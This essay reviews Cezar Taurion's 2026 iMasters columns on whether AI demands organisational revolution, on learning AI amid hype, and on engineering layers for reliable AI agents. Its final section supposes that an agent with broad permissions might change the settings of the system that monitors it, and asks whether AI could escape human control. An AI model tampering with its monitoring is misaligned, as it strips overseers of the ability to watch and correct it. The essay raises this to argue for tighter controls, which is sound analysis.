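In *Se a IA exige uma revolução organizacional*, published by iMasters on 26 June 2026, Taurion responded to an article calling for radical change in how companies organise themselves. He wrote that it was too early to be so categorical, since the companies that build the most advanced AI still have hierarchies, budgets and departments, and the consultancies that recommend a revolution haven't had one themselves. His caution may surprise readers of his 2017 article, in which he told chief executives that they had no alternative to digital transformation.

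He gave two main reasons. The first was that electricity, the internet and the cloud all changed the economy, but old and new methods coexisted for a long time, and some of the largest productivity gains came decades later. The second was that hierarchies not only move information but also settle conflicts over money and priorities and make somebody responsible for the result. AI may make coordination easier, but people will still want different things. He argued that a company that delegates a task to AI is still accountable for the outcome.

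The second reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on AI spreading as slowly as electricity did. Taurion described AI's spread as uneven, with software development, digital marketing and customer service ahead of heavy industry and the public sector. He also thought many companies were already changing how they work inside their existing structures, so the change may not show in their organisation charts.

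The behaviour of large technology firms is weaker evidence than Taurion made it out to be. A profitable company with tens of thousands of employees is unlikely to revolutionize its management. If AI makes a very different kind of company possible, the first examples will probably be new firms. Taurion would have made this point when he worked with startups.

He turned to individual careers on 2 July in iMasters' *Aprender IA virou diferencial. Acreditar no hype não é obrigatório* ("Learning AI has become an advantage. Believing the hype is optional", 2026). A colleague had told him that it hardly matters whether a programmer believes in AI, because recruiters do. Taurion agreed that learning AI was rational, but he didn't accept demand for a skill as proof that the skill benefits employers. Job descriptions mix real requirements with fashionable words, and "experience with AI" can mean building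 complex agents or just using a coding assistant well.

He mentioned studies that found modest productivity gains but didn't name them, so readers can't tell how old they are. Their age matters because, as he wrote later that month, frameworks for building agents can become obsolete within a few months. His advice to learn the tools and judge them by results is good, but programmers need to keep judging them as the tools change.

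### Reliability and control

In *A IA deixou de ser um problema de modelos*, published by iMasters on 15 July 2026, Taurion argued that the main difficulty in a growing number of business uses is now the engineering around the model rather than the model itself. As with earlier machine-learning prototypes, a demonstration avoids most of the problems that arise in daily use. An agent that makes a mistake may approve a payment, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

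He therefore recommended surrounding the model with several layers of ordinary software. One layer lets the company change suppliers without rebuilding everything. Another calls the model only when it is needed, since a simple database query is often faster, cheaper and more predictable. Others monitor the agent's behaviour, find the right documents for it and detect when there isn't enough evidence for an answer. Each agent should have its own identity and permissions, much like an employee. He wrote that these measures make the system more reliable, though they don't make the model more intelligent.

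His evidence was the familiar gap between impressive demonstrations and disappointing projects, and he had written about AI's limitations for NeoFeed as early as 2019. The advice is sensible, and most of it would have suited any business software of the past thirty years. But the software inside the layers can now act on them. An agent with broad permissions might change the settings of the system that monitors it. Good engineering would make this harder, for instance by denying the agent access to that system. But the model is still part of the problem, because how much the layers have to withstand depends on how it behaves.

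Taurion wrote in the same column, "The greater the autonomy, the greater the need for control mechanisms." He was talking about agents inside companies, and by controls he meant permissions, audits and monitoring. His 1 July remark about the real risks of more capable models was broader, but he didn't say which ones. It is unconfirmed whether he thinks AI could escape human control altogether.
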